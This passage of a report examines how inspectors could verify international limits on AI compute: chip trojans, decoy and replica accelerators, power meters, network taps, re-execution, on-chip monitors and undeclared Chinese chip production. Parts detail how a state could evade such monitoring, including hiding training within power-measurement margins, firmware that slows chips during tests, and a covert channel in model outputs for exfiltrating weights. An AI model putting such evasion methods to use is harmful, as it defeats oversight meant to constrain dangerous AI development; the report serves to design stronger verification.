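None of these defences stops a chip that was modified at the fab and then certified in the normal way, and under some rules a few such chips could do a lot of damage. O'Gara and colleagues consider a limit on the size of a training cluster, which a developer might try to evade by training one model on two supposedly separate clusters. The clusters would need to share only their averaged model updates, which a few compromised devices could carry between them. If ten of the 10,000 chips in two equal clusters were compromised, inspectors who checked a random 300 with a perfect test would have about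 a 26% chance of finding at least one.

A limit on the total number of operations is more robust, because a modified chip can hide only its own operations. To hide a large training run, the state would have to modify a large fraction of its chips, which random sampling is good at detecting. Treaty drafters could therefore reduce the need for perfect chips by choosing rules that a few modified chips cannot defeat.

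### The price in secrets, hardware and time

The most obvious political objection to checking whole designs is that it could expose the trade secrets that give leading chip designers and foundries part of their advantage. Harack and colleagues expect the companies' home states to see this exposure as a major economic risk, and perhaps a military one. They predict intense opposition unless someone develops a way to verify production without revealing the secrets.

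Baker and colleagues reply that the disclosures may harm chip designers less than they first appear to. Greater confidence in a product's security could partly compensate its designer, AI tools could help find vulnerabilities in the disclosed design, and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading intellectual property in AI chips. The last reply is the weakest, because a design that one rival has stolen may still be secret from the rest, and a theft a few years ago is little evidence that the designs companies are working on now have been stolen.

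O'Gara and colleagues recommend publishing how a governance mechanism works and nothing else about the chip, partly because wider disclosure could help people steal the design or get around its security features. That would reassure a chip's owner that the mechanism was not spying on them. It would not satisfy inspectors worried about a decoy root of trust, because they need to see how the rest of the chip connects to the root of trust.

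The two sides might instead examine the design on a computer that reports only whether it passed. Baker and colleagues point out that this is secure only if both sides have other reasons to trust the computer, which raises the original problem again. Building the computer from simpler chips might solve this. Harack and colleagues say that people can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, although such chips would be far slower. Slowness matters less for a machine that checks designs than for one that trains AI models, but a modern chip design is so large that the check might still take too long.

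Replacing hardware could be enormously expensive. Baker and colleagues give the example of four million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion to replace. Four million is slightly more than one estimate of the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023. At the same price, replacing ten million would cost $300 billion.

This overstates the cost if states replace their chips gradually. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last around three years or that owners upgrade every two, so states could introduce verifiable chips as they replaced old ones. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that states could begin with methods that are closer to ready and adopt on-chip verification later. They also leave open the possibility that existing security features are good enough, despite their problems.

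Frequent upgrades help with the cost but make the review harder. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has vulnerabilities unless it has received extreme scrutiny for years or even decades. If a new accelerator appears every two years, inspectors might finish studying one design only after its successor had replaced it. Designers could reduce the work by keeping the same security block across generations, so inspectors would mainly need to recheck how it connects to each new chip.

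### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

National regulators, as well as treaty inspectors, can distrust chip designers. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator referred to calls by US legislators for tracking features in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, but its announcement included no technical evidence of a backdoor.

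Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. O’Gara and colleagues cite the same chip as a warning to anyone proposing governance features, because concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted.

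The denial may well have been true, but a buyer had no good way to check it. A designer can submit documents and test results, and a suspicious government can reply that they describe a different chip or leave something out. Bloomberg reported within two weeks of the summons that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20. Beijing also had commercial reasons to favour domestic chips, so it is unclear how much of the suspicion was sincere.

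In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their locations, and said it planned to publish the source code of the part that customers install. The published code would let customers see what that software collects, but for them to check what else is in the chip, Nvidia would have to disclose the design and give them a way to match it to the silicon.

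## The view that monitoring should not depend on the accelerator

Under a third group of proposals, inspectors would treat every accelerator as a possible decoy, replica or modified chip and check it from outside. They would tap its network cables, meter its power supply and repeat some of its declared work on machines they trust. They would not need to read the accelerator's design because they would not rely on anything it reported.

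One argument for this approach, made by Baker and colleagues, is that if the same chip runs AI workloads and reports on them, making it more secure may mean slowing it down, delaying its release or changing its suppliers. A separate monitor does not have to train AI models, so it can be slower and simpler, and it can come from a supplier the inspectors trust.

Inspectors could also attach monitors to accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that accelerators with new built-in features would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work on the features.

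With outside checks, inspectors also don't need to find a trojan before anyone triggers it. A dormant trojan conceals nothing, and once the state uses it, the extra work it conceals should affect the chip's power use, traffic or results. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about backdoors in software that a state submits for checking. Inspectors can sample the inputs the state used, so they only have to detect backdoors that were active.

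### Taps, meters and repeated work

A network tap copies data passing along a connection, and what it can reveal depends on where it is. Petrie and Aarne give approximate data rates for Nvidia's H100 of 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second towards the wider network. Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues propose keeping only random samples.

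The samples would include kernels, the small programs that an accelerator receives and runs. Inspectors could rerun some kernels on trusted chips to check that the accelerator executes them correctly. They would also have to show that the sampled kernels and data came only from the declared program, which Baker and colleagues say is an unsolved problem. A tap that can send data as well as copy it could test for decoys directly, by filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and then reading it back.

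Power meters are simpler to install but harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak rate of arithmetic, depending on the work and how well the software suits the hardware. They propose "compute accounting", in which inspectors estimate a cluster's total computation and check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. If the inspectors assume that the declared work ran very efficiently, an honest operator with poor software will seem to be hiding something. If they assume it ran inefficiently, a dishonest operator can finish the declared work faster than expected and use the spare time for undeclared work.

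Re-execution tests the declaration itself. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and check whether the result approximately matches the second. For a model that answers users' requests, they could rerun a random sample of those requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records.

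A successful rerun shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but the state might have computed the result on other chips or constructed a false record that passes. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a random starting point for training and a random order for the data, which would make false records harder to prepare. The rerun also needs trustworthy hardware. If inspectors use the same model of accelerator as the state, their chips may contain the same trojan. They could have the state convert its code for a different chip. They could also emulate the suspect chip in software, but this could cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

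The three methods detect different kinds of substitution.

| Method | Decoy that does no work | Chip faster than declared | Chip that misreports what it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Exposes it if the declared work should produce traffic, or if the tap can run a memory test | May show more work than the declared model could do | Exposes hidden work whose data crosses the tapped connection |
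| Power meter | Exposes a unit that draws too little power, but a heater could imitate the average | Weak if the chip is also more energy-efficient than declared | May show excess energy or an unexpected pattern |
| Re-execution | Exposes missing or false results, unless other chips supplied the right ones | Cannot expose it without separate evidence of how long the work took | Exposes false results, but not extra work left out of the declaration |

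A faster chip is the hardest case for a power meter. If a chip has twice the declared speed and uses half the expected energy per operation, it can do the declared work in half the time and hidden work in the other half, while its total energy use looks normal. So inspectors would still need to compare the peak performance of a few chips with that of known devices.

### Energy and traffic in a cluster with 1,000 hidden chips

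Suppose a state declares 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers and reports that they spent 30 days answering users' requests with a language model. In reality, 9,000 of them handled all the requests and the other 1,000 trained a forbidden model. The calculation ignores the power that idle chips use.

1. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the requests and estimate that the declared work needed 2,880 megawatt-hours, an average of 400 watts per declared chip.
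2. Their meters recorded 3,384 megawatt-hours, which is 504 more than expected.
3. A chip that trains at 700 watts for 30 days uses 0.504 megawatt-hours, so the excess is enough for 1,000 such chips.

The inspectors can act on this excess only if it is larger than their margin of error. The excess is 17.5% of the expected energy, so a margin of 17.5% would hide all 1,000 chips. A margin of 10% would hide about 570, and 1% about 57. In a cluster ten times larger, the same margins would hide ten times as many chips.

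The margin could be large when the state is trying to hide computation from the meters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, use measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden computation a power recording cannot rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the cluster's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy could hide at least 41%. The amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9% with the most restrictions on the state, including a rule that lets inspectors rerun the declared work under the conditions they observed.

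Traffic between servers might reveal the training more clearly. If each server has its own copy of the language model, the servers exchange little data, perhaps 1 gigabyte per second each, or 1,250 gigabytes per second in total. Chips that train one model together must repeatedly combine their updates. If the 125 servers doing the training each exchange 40 gigabytes per second, the total rises to 6,250 gigabytes per second, five times what the inspectors expect. If the inspectors allow a 10% margin, the state could hide only about three such servers, or 25 chips.

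But the state could hide all 1,000 chips within the same 10% margin if it combined updates less often and cut the training traffic to 1 gigabyte per second per server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will make many methods of classifying workloads less reliable against a determined cheat. Inspectors should therefore check energy use as well, because the arithmetic still uses energy when the servers communicate less often.

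### Putting a monitor on every accelerator

The most ambitious proposals would give each accelerator its own monitor. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in which a sealed enclosure holds an accelerator, its memory and a separate secure processor. All data and instructions must pass through the processor, which could report on the accelerator's work or block work that breaks an agreed rule. The parties could update the rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator.

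For inspections, a simpler enclosure might be enough. Petrie and Aarne say that it only has to show evidence of tampering, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. They call a monitor on the main data path an "interlock", and argue that it can work without anyone knowing or trusting the accelerator's internal workings. To check results, the monitor could repeat a small random part of each calculation. They suggest that it would be useful even with only as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's total.

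The monitor is independent of the accelerator only if its evidence is too. One task that Petrie and Aarne consider is counting the operations used to train a model. Each monitor would count its own accelerator's operations and attach the count to any data it sent, so that the next monitor received a record of how much computation had gone into the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting the count from the accelerator's own counters, its kernels or its power use. A modified accelerator could falsify its counters, so inspectors who distrust the chip would have to use the kernels or power use, which are less direct.

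### Inspecting the monitor instead

A state that can counterfeit an accelerator might also counterfeit a monitor, or add a trojan to a genuine one. Inspectors would therefore have to ask the same questions about both devices, but several should be easier to answer for the monitor.

The monitor's design can be public, because it need not contain an accelerator company's trade secrets. It can be small enough for experts to study in detail, and slow enough that a fab can make it with larger features, which are easier to image. Petrie and Aarne also suggest building it from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA has a more uniform structure, so irregularities may be easier to find. Engineers can also vary the configuration without changing the monitor's function, which makes it harder to plan a trojan in advance.

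*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that if rival states cannot agree on one manufacturer, each side could make its own monitoring processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. A state could not falsify a report by corrupting only its own processor, but it could shut down the other side's accelerators by deliberately making its processor produce a different output.

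Someone would also have to check the finished monitors. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in 1,000 and imaging at least some of those in detail. They calculate that if 1,000 monitors were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to sample about three in 1,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

Putting a monitor on every accelerator would still mean making and installing millions of devices. Putting one on each rack would require far fewer, but Baker and colleagues expect the measurements to be less precise. Petrie and Aarne also think that a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and an enclosure for Nvidia's B200 would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat.

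### Assuring the inspected state

A device that reads everything entering and leaving an accelerator would be well suited to espionage, so the inspected state has its own reasons to distrust it. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same device, the inspected state take apart a random sample, and the devices have no internet connection. Inspectors could read the records on site while the owner watches, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. Petrie and colleagues likewise rule out any "phoning home" without the owner's permission.

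Re-execution is more sensitive, because inspectors need access to the state's models and data. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the trusted computers. The inspectors would supply and secure them, while the state would control what left the building, including radio signals and storage devices that staff might carry out. The state would try to let out little more than the result of each check.

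Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides. All traffic entering or leaving the data centre would pass through it, and the inspectors would receive only hashes of the contents. Optical splitters, passive components that divide a beam of light, would give both sides a copy of the signals so that each could check the other's equipment. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the gateway needed, so neither could use them to hide a message. The inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the state to submit the matching data to a secure facility for re-execution.

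The gateway reduces the need to find trojans in the monitoring equipment, since each side can watch what the other's processors produce. But it depends on physical security, because a single hidden cable would bypass it.

### Prototypes and tests up to 2026

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a flexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts. It would cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and they did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne referred to an existing prototype that took high-resolution power measurements. This is still well short of a sealed interlock that checks all of an accelerator's traffic.

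Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's accelerators to the wider network. Existing commercial products show that a separate component can inspect and encrypt traffic at high speed. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers, and current cards can process up to 100 gigabytes per second. However, Amazon's cards protect the hardware's owner from its customers, and an interlock used to enforce a treaty would have to guard against the owner.

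The 2026 gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Earlier devices have modified network traffic at the higher speed, so the simulation's slowness may be due more to the software than to the design. The complete gateway still needs a hardware demonstration and tests by specialists trying to defeat it.

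Power monitoring has progressed further, because researchers have measured real accelerators. Besides the A100 measurements, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refers to recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200s during training, inference and non-AI work. Some recordings include training hidden in declared inference, which is much closer to a treaty violation than honestly labelled workloads are.

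### Hidden traffic and disguised work

Taps can reveal only the data that passes through them. An accelerator and its memory share a package, and Baker and colleagues think that inserting a tap there would be very difficult. The links between neighbouring accelerators are also hard to tap because they are fast and often proprietary. Taps between servers are more practical, but a state could train a small model inside one server without sending any traffic through them. Taps also can't read encrypted traffic unless the state shares its keys in some protected way.

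More generally, inspectors may see the work and believe a false explanation of it. Baker and colleagues describe several ways a state could inflate its declared work. It could claim to have repeated a calculation that it ran once, submit a program with unnecessary steps that it never executed, or predict a large model's answers with less computation and claim to have run the model. The reported output could still be correct, and the state would have spare computing time to use elsewhere. Inspectors could limit repeated work and require intermediate results as well as final ones, but Baker and colleagues expect the unnecessary steps to be hardest to deal with.

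A state could also hide the results of forbidden work in permitted output. Rerunning a language model does not always give exactly the same answer, because the model chooses its words partly at random and there are small rounding differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would let a state hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel would carry about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a copy of a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the state controls every output and that all the chips are answering requests. Software that always gives the same answer on the same hardware could largely close the channel.

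Baker and colleagues expect outside monitoring, even with better equipment, to suit agreements that can tolerate a significant margin of error. They think an agreement is more likely to tolerate such a margin in its early years, because developers are learning to reach the same AI capabilities with less computation. A margin that hides a harmless amount of computing power when states sign the agreement could therefore hide enough for a serious violation a few years later.

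## Whether a state with its own fabs could build a convincing replica

How hard a replica is to build depends mostly on whose chip the state is copying. If the declared chip is foreign, the replica has to match another company's die, memory system, package, speed and power draw, and it has to sign messages with a key locked inside the original. If the state is copying its own chip, it already has the design, the masks and perhaps the keys. It also supplies the reference chip that inspectors would compare the others with.

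A treaty that included China would probably raise both problems, because Chinese data centres use Nvidia accelerators as well as domestic ones. China is also the best public example of a state trying to make advanced accelerators without foreign fabs.

### How close Chinese chips are to Nvidia's

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, increasingly relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make them. Huawei's main accelerator for 2026 is the Ascend 950. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), large systems built from it were in commercial use by September. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) says customers in China could start renting such systems on 30 September, and customers abroad on 30 November.

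The 950 comes in two versions with the same computing die. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory than the 950PR and is the closer match to Nvidia's B300. The table compares the 950DT with the B300, mostly using specifications and estimates compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 4-nanometre class, from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC | Probably SMIC's N+3, in the 5–7 nanometre class |
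| Computing dies | Two, each near the maximum size of about 850 mm² | Two, each about 400 mm² |
| Peak throughput with 4-bit numbers | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 terabytes per second | 4 terabytes per second |
| Power | Up to 1,400 watts | 600 watts for a card with the related 950PR |

The B300 has almost seven times the throughput of the 950DT. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT has about half the throughput of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its next generation, Rubin.

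Some of the Huawei figures are uncertain. Epoch AI lists the 950PR at 2 petaflops, but Tom's Hardware reports 1.56 for the Atlas 350, a card built on it. Accounts of the older Ascend 910C differ even more. Tom's Hardware reports up to 0.8 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, which is close to an H100. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says Huawei had probably meant the 910C to double the performance of the earlier 910B but cut its specifications back to the 910B's level, possibly because of manufacturing problems.

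### What a copy of the B300 would need

Suppose China wanted 1,000 replicas of the B300, to leave in a declared data centre while the genuine chips went elsewhere. Making enough large dies would be wasteful, because a single defect can ruin a die and a bigger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is:

**e^(−DA)**

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, about 35% of the 950's dies would work, and about 11% of dies as large as the B300's. These estimates all depend on the 70% figure, which Epoch AI assumed for the illustration. Manufacturers can also salvage some defective dies by switching off the faulty parts.

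A government might accept a yield of 11%, though it would be ruinous for a company. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies of 850 mm², and six or seven of them would work. Each replica needs two, and Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that 80% of packages survive assembly. The state would therefore need about 380 wafers for 1,000 replicas. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively puts SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so the replicas would use less than 1% of one month's capacity.

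Memory is scarcer. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the computing dies. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that domestic suppliers can provide enough HBM for only about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, and that smuggled HBM might be enough for another 80,000. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative because it rests on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenues. But 1,000 replicas with eight stacks each would need only 8,000 stacks, about 2.5% of what 80,000 950DTs would use. If some of the smuggled memory is recent enough, the state could probably find the right parts for a small batch.

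The computing dies are a harder problem, even in small numbers. If Huawei enlarged the 950's two dies to the size of the B300's and throughput grew in proportion, the chip would reach about 4.3 petaflops, a third of what the replica needs. The rest of the gap comes from transistor density and speed, the chip's power limit and how well the designers arranged the arithmetic units. Stolen design files would help with the arrangement, but engineers would have to adapt them to SMIC's process, because a layout drawn for one foundry's process does not work on another's.

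The density gap is larger for Rubin. TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's N+3 fits 113 million. At half the density, a circuit that fills the largest possible die has to be split across two, and anyone who looks inside the package can count the dies.

The replica would also have to run Nvidia's software. Programs compiled for an Nvidia chip use instructions specific to Nvidia's hardware, which Huawei's Ascend chips cannot run directly. An Ascend chip could translate the instructions as the program ran, but this would slow it down. Moving AI work to Ascend is difficult even without disguising the chip. Epoch AI says that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

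Finally, each replica needs a valid key. The state would own 1,000 genuine chips, each containing a valid key, so it would not have to break into Nvidia. But it would have to extract each key without ruining the chip, which it meant to use elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes protecting this key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

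Even a state that could build a convincing replica of a B300 might have little reason to swap it for the original. If the replica performed as well as a B300, the state could use it at the secret site instead. A swap makes most sense when the replica is worse than the original, and then a performance test should expose it.

These obstacles apply to current chips. Nvidia's B200 appeared in late 2024, and Epoch AI expects the first Huawei Ascend chip with roughly the same peak performance in late 2028. If Huawei stays three or four years behind, it will always have chips fast enough to pass for some older Nvidia model that is still in use. The speed test would then lose its value for the oldest declared chips first.

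### Tests that would expose a weaker copy

Inspectors could start with an X-ray of the package, which does not damage it. A real B300 should have two large computing dies and eight stacks of memory, in the same positions as in one the inspectors had bought themselves. Even a photograph can give clues about the memory. Epoch AI noticed in a purported image of Huawei's 950PR that the memory was too far from the computing dies to be HBM, which suggested that Huawei had used a slower type.

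A careful forger could add blank silicon to make the dies look the right size. Inspectors could detect that by opening a few chips, measuring the dies and checking how densely the transistors are packed. Under a microscope, a die from a 7-nanometre process should not pass for one from a 3-nanometre process.

A timed test is cheaper and catches copies that look right but have inferior circuits. It could go as follows:

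1. Inspectors disconnect the server from the network, so that it cannot pass the work to a better chip somewhere else. They use their own clock.
2. They fill the chip's memory with random numbers and have it read 100 gigabytes back in an order they choose on the spot, combining the numbers into a short answer. At full speed this takes a B300 about 13 milliseconds. It would take a 950DT 25 milliseconds and an Atlas 350 about 71, given the memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second that TrendForce reports for that card.
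3. They have the chip multiply large tables of random 4-bit numbers, for a total of a billion billion operations. A B300 needs 74 seconds at its peak rate, and a 950DT needs 500.
4. They check some of the answers, and measure how much energy the chip used.

Real chips do not reach their peak rates, so inspectors would have to allow some extra time. But even if a genuine B300 ran at half its peak rate, it would finish the multiplication in 148 seconds, less than a third of the time the 950DT would need at its full peak rate.

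The energy measurement guards against a state secretly connecting several slow chips in place of one fast chip. Matching the peak throughput of one B300 would take about nine Atlas 350 cards, which would together draw about 5,200 watts, compared with 1,400 for the B300. The B300 performs about 9.6 trillion operations a second per watt, and the Atlas 350 about 2.6 trillion.

Together, these tests look strong enough to expose a Chinese copy of a leading Nvidia chip in 2026. Nobody has published results of these tests on a purpose-built forgery, but a forger would have to overcome a large shortfall in raw performance, which is limited by the chip's circuits.

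### Fast chips declared as slow ones

The same tests are much weaker against a chip that is better than the state claims. Although a slow chip cannot finish a timed test early, a fast chip's firmware might detect the test and lower the clock speed, or leave half the arithmetic units idle until the test ends.

A state could exploit this with a foreign chip, but it would be easier with its own because nobody else knows how fast that chip should be. The state might also have an innocent explanation, since the reported cuts to the 910C show that a manufacturer may sell a chip at well below its intended speed. From outside, a part switched off because it is defective looks the same as one the state is keeping in reserve.

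Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to check a chip's specifications. The approximate way is to compare the chip with known devices. To catch a chip made to run below its real capability, the comparison has to include features that cannot be disguised, such as die area and manufacturing process. A chip with two 400 mm² dies from SMIC's N+3 process, like the 950, should be capable of about 2 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. If the state declared half of that, inspectors would have reason to ask what the rest of the silicon was for. They could not be sure the declaration was false, because a worse design or a large cache, which stores data on the die, would also take up area.

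The precise way to measure a chip's peak throughput is to delayer and scan the chip, count the operations it can perform in each clock cycle, and multiply that count by the clock speed. The clock speed is measured separately, for instance from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A chip with 500,000 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per cycle, would reach 1 petaflop at a billion cycles per second and 2 petaflops at two billion.

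Counting the units seems more reliable than measuring the clock speed, because the state could raise the speed after the test. Inspectors would need to work out the highest speed that the circuit, its cooling and its power supply could sustain, or arrange for measurements to continue after they left. They would also have to confirm that any disabled units were permanently disconnected, by examining the tiny fuses that manufacturers blow to disconnect them.

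Huawei's range shows how a false declaration might work. The 950PR and 950DT contain the same computing die, but the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. A state could declare a hall of 950PRs and install 950DTs, which would be better at answering users' requests and at training. It could easily slow the 950DTs' memory down for a test. The swap would be harder to hide from an X-ray, because the two kinds of memory would probably sit in different places in the package.

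### Fakes and diversions in the chip trade

Commercial fraud illustrates some of the ways people pass off one chip as another, although the victims are usually customers rather than inspectors. For years, dishonest sellers have rewritten the firmware of old Nvidia consumer graphics cards so that they show up as newer, more expensive models. In 2018 the developers of GPU-Z, a free program that displays a card's specifications, added a warning for these fakes, because the program could recognise the old chip despite its new name. Buyers could also discover the fraud by running a demanding game, since changing the firmware does not make the card faster.

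The documented attempts to fool inspectors have been even simpler. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors. The smuggler then shipped them to China. The chips were genuine, so they would have passed any hardware test. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants moved labels onto fake servers.

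The smugglers in these cases did not need sophisticated replicas, because the checks they faced were so weak that genuine chips brought in temporarily, or empty boxes with the right stickers, could be enough. Their methods therefore do not show that such replicas are impossible. To get past stricter inspections, a government determined to cheat would have to consider something more expensive, and past commercial fraud provides little evidence of how well that would work.

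### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

A better-resourced deception was about where chips came from. US export controls prevent TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around them in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. TrendForce reports that sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, say the total was more than two million dies, enough for about one million 910C accelerators.

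Once outsiders had the chips, they could identify who made the dies. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyze them, announced that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights examined multiple samples and found computing dies made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

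The paperwork hid the buyer long enough for TSMC to produce dies in enormous numbers, but the dies were still recognisable as TSMC's. Each foundry's process has characteristic dimensions, materials and ways of building up layers, so an analyst who has opened many TSMC chips can recognise another. This helps inspectors who suspect that a supposedly foreign chip is a domestic copy. A convincing Chinese replica of a B300 would have to contain dies made by TSMC, or dies that looked as if they were.

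The case also shows how confusing the origins of a single model can be. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes on a reference page that SMIC makes the 910C's computing dies using its 7-nanometre N+2 process. That does not match the samples TechInsights opened, but both could be right if Huawei has used two suppliers. In that case, inspectors could not treat every difference between two 910Cs as a sign of cheating. A state might even declare two suppliers so that units from a secret third source would attract less attention.

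Tracing a chip to its foundry doesn't expose a replica made on the same production line as the genuine chip. If SMIC made an extra 10,000 Ascend dies with the usual masks, TechInsights would correctly trace them to SMIC, but that would not distinguish them from the genuine ones.

### A second production run of a domestic chip

An extra chip made with the same masks, machines and materials as the declared chips differs from them only in being undeclared. Inspectors can't identify it with X-rays, timing tests or a microscope. They have to notice that there are too many chips, or that one is missing from the registry.

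A state might prefer to build a variant, such as an accelerator that looks the same from the outside but lacks the governance feature. Inspectors could in principle find the difference by imaging the circuit, depending on how small a change they could detect.

The table estimates what 10,000 undeclared 950DTs would require, using the illustrative 35% yield, two dies per chip and an 80% success rate in packaging.

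| Requirement | Amount | Would inspectors at the chip fab notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | None for an exact copy, at least one new mask for a variant | They could spot an undeclared new mask, but using an existing one looks like normal production |
| Wafers | About 500 | Probably, if they counted every wafer in and out, but occasional visits could miss them |
| High-bandwidth memory | 40,000 stacks, about 4% of the estimated domestic supply for 950DTs in 2026 | No, because other companies make the memory at other sites |
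| Packaging and testing | 10,000 finished packages | No, if it happens elsewhere |
| Staff | Few extra operators, but someone has to falsify the records | Possibly, through interviews or a whistleblower |

The wafers are the easiest part to hide among ordinary production. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month, so an extra 500 spread over a year would add about 0.2%. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Secret fabs, which inspectors at SMIC would never visit, raise different problems.

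A state could declare every wafer but understate how many of the dies worked, so counting wafers is not enough. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If 35% of the dies worked and Huawei reported 34%, it could hide enough dies for about 30,000 accelerators a year, or about 3% of its output. Inspectors could not detect such a small discrepancy from general knowledge of the industry, especially since outside estimates of SMIC's yields are so rough. They would have to track the rejected dies as well as the good ones, test a random sample of the rejects, and watch all the rejects being destroyed.

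Dies made before the treaty are another potential source. Huawei did not package its TSMC dies all at once, and SemiAnalysis calls the remainder a "die bank". A state with a similar reserve could turn it into finished accelerators long after inspectors had arrived at its fabs. Bare dies are small enough to store almost anywhere, and an accurate record of current production would not include them. Inspectors would therefore need access to past production records and to the companies that package the dies.

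The shortage of domestic HBM helps inspectors. Chinese AI companies badly want the memory, so customers might ask about 40,000 missing stacks. But this depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses a more plentiful kind of memory, and the HBM shortage should ease as Chinese manufacturers expand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chain is narrow. To account for a domestic accelerator, inspectors would have to track the memory and packaging companies as well as the chip fab.

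A variant would be harder to keep secret than an exact copy. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a mask. The standard process involves several layers of approval, a paper trail and physical tests for anomalies. A government could order a company to skip these steps, but the people who usually do them might wonder why. Most operators making an exact copy would be doing their normal jobs and would have no reason to suspect anything.

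Building a variant that could pass close inspection would also require specialists in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at offensive work. Another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a safe way to report a violation. This would be harder in a state that trained its specialists in secret, and the interviews include no count for China.

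### A blind trial with purpose-built substitutes

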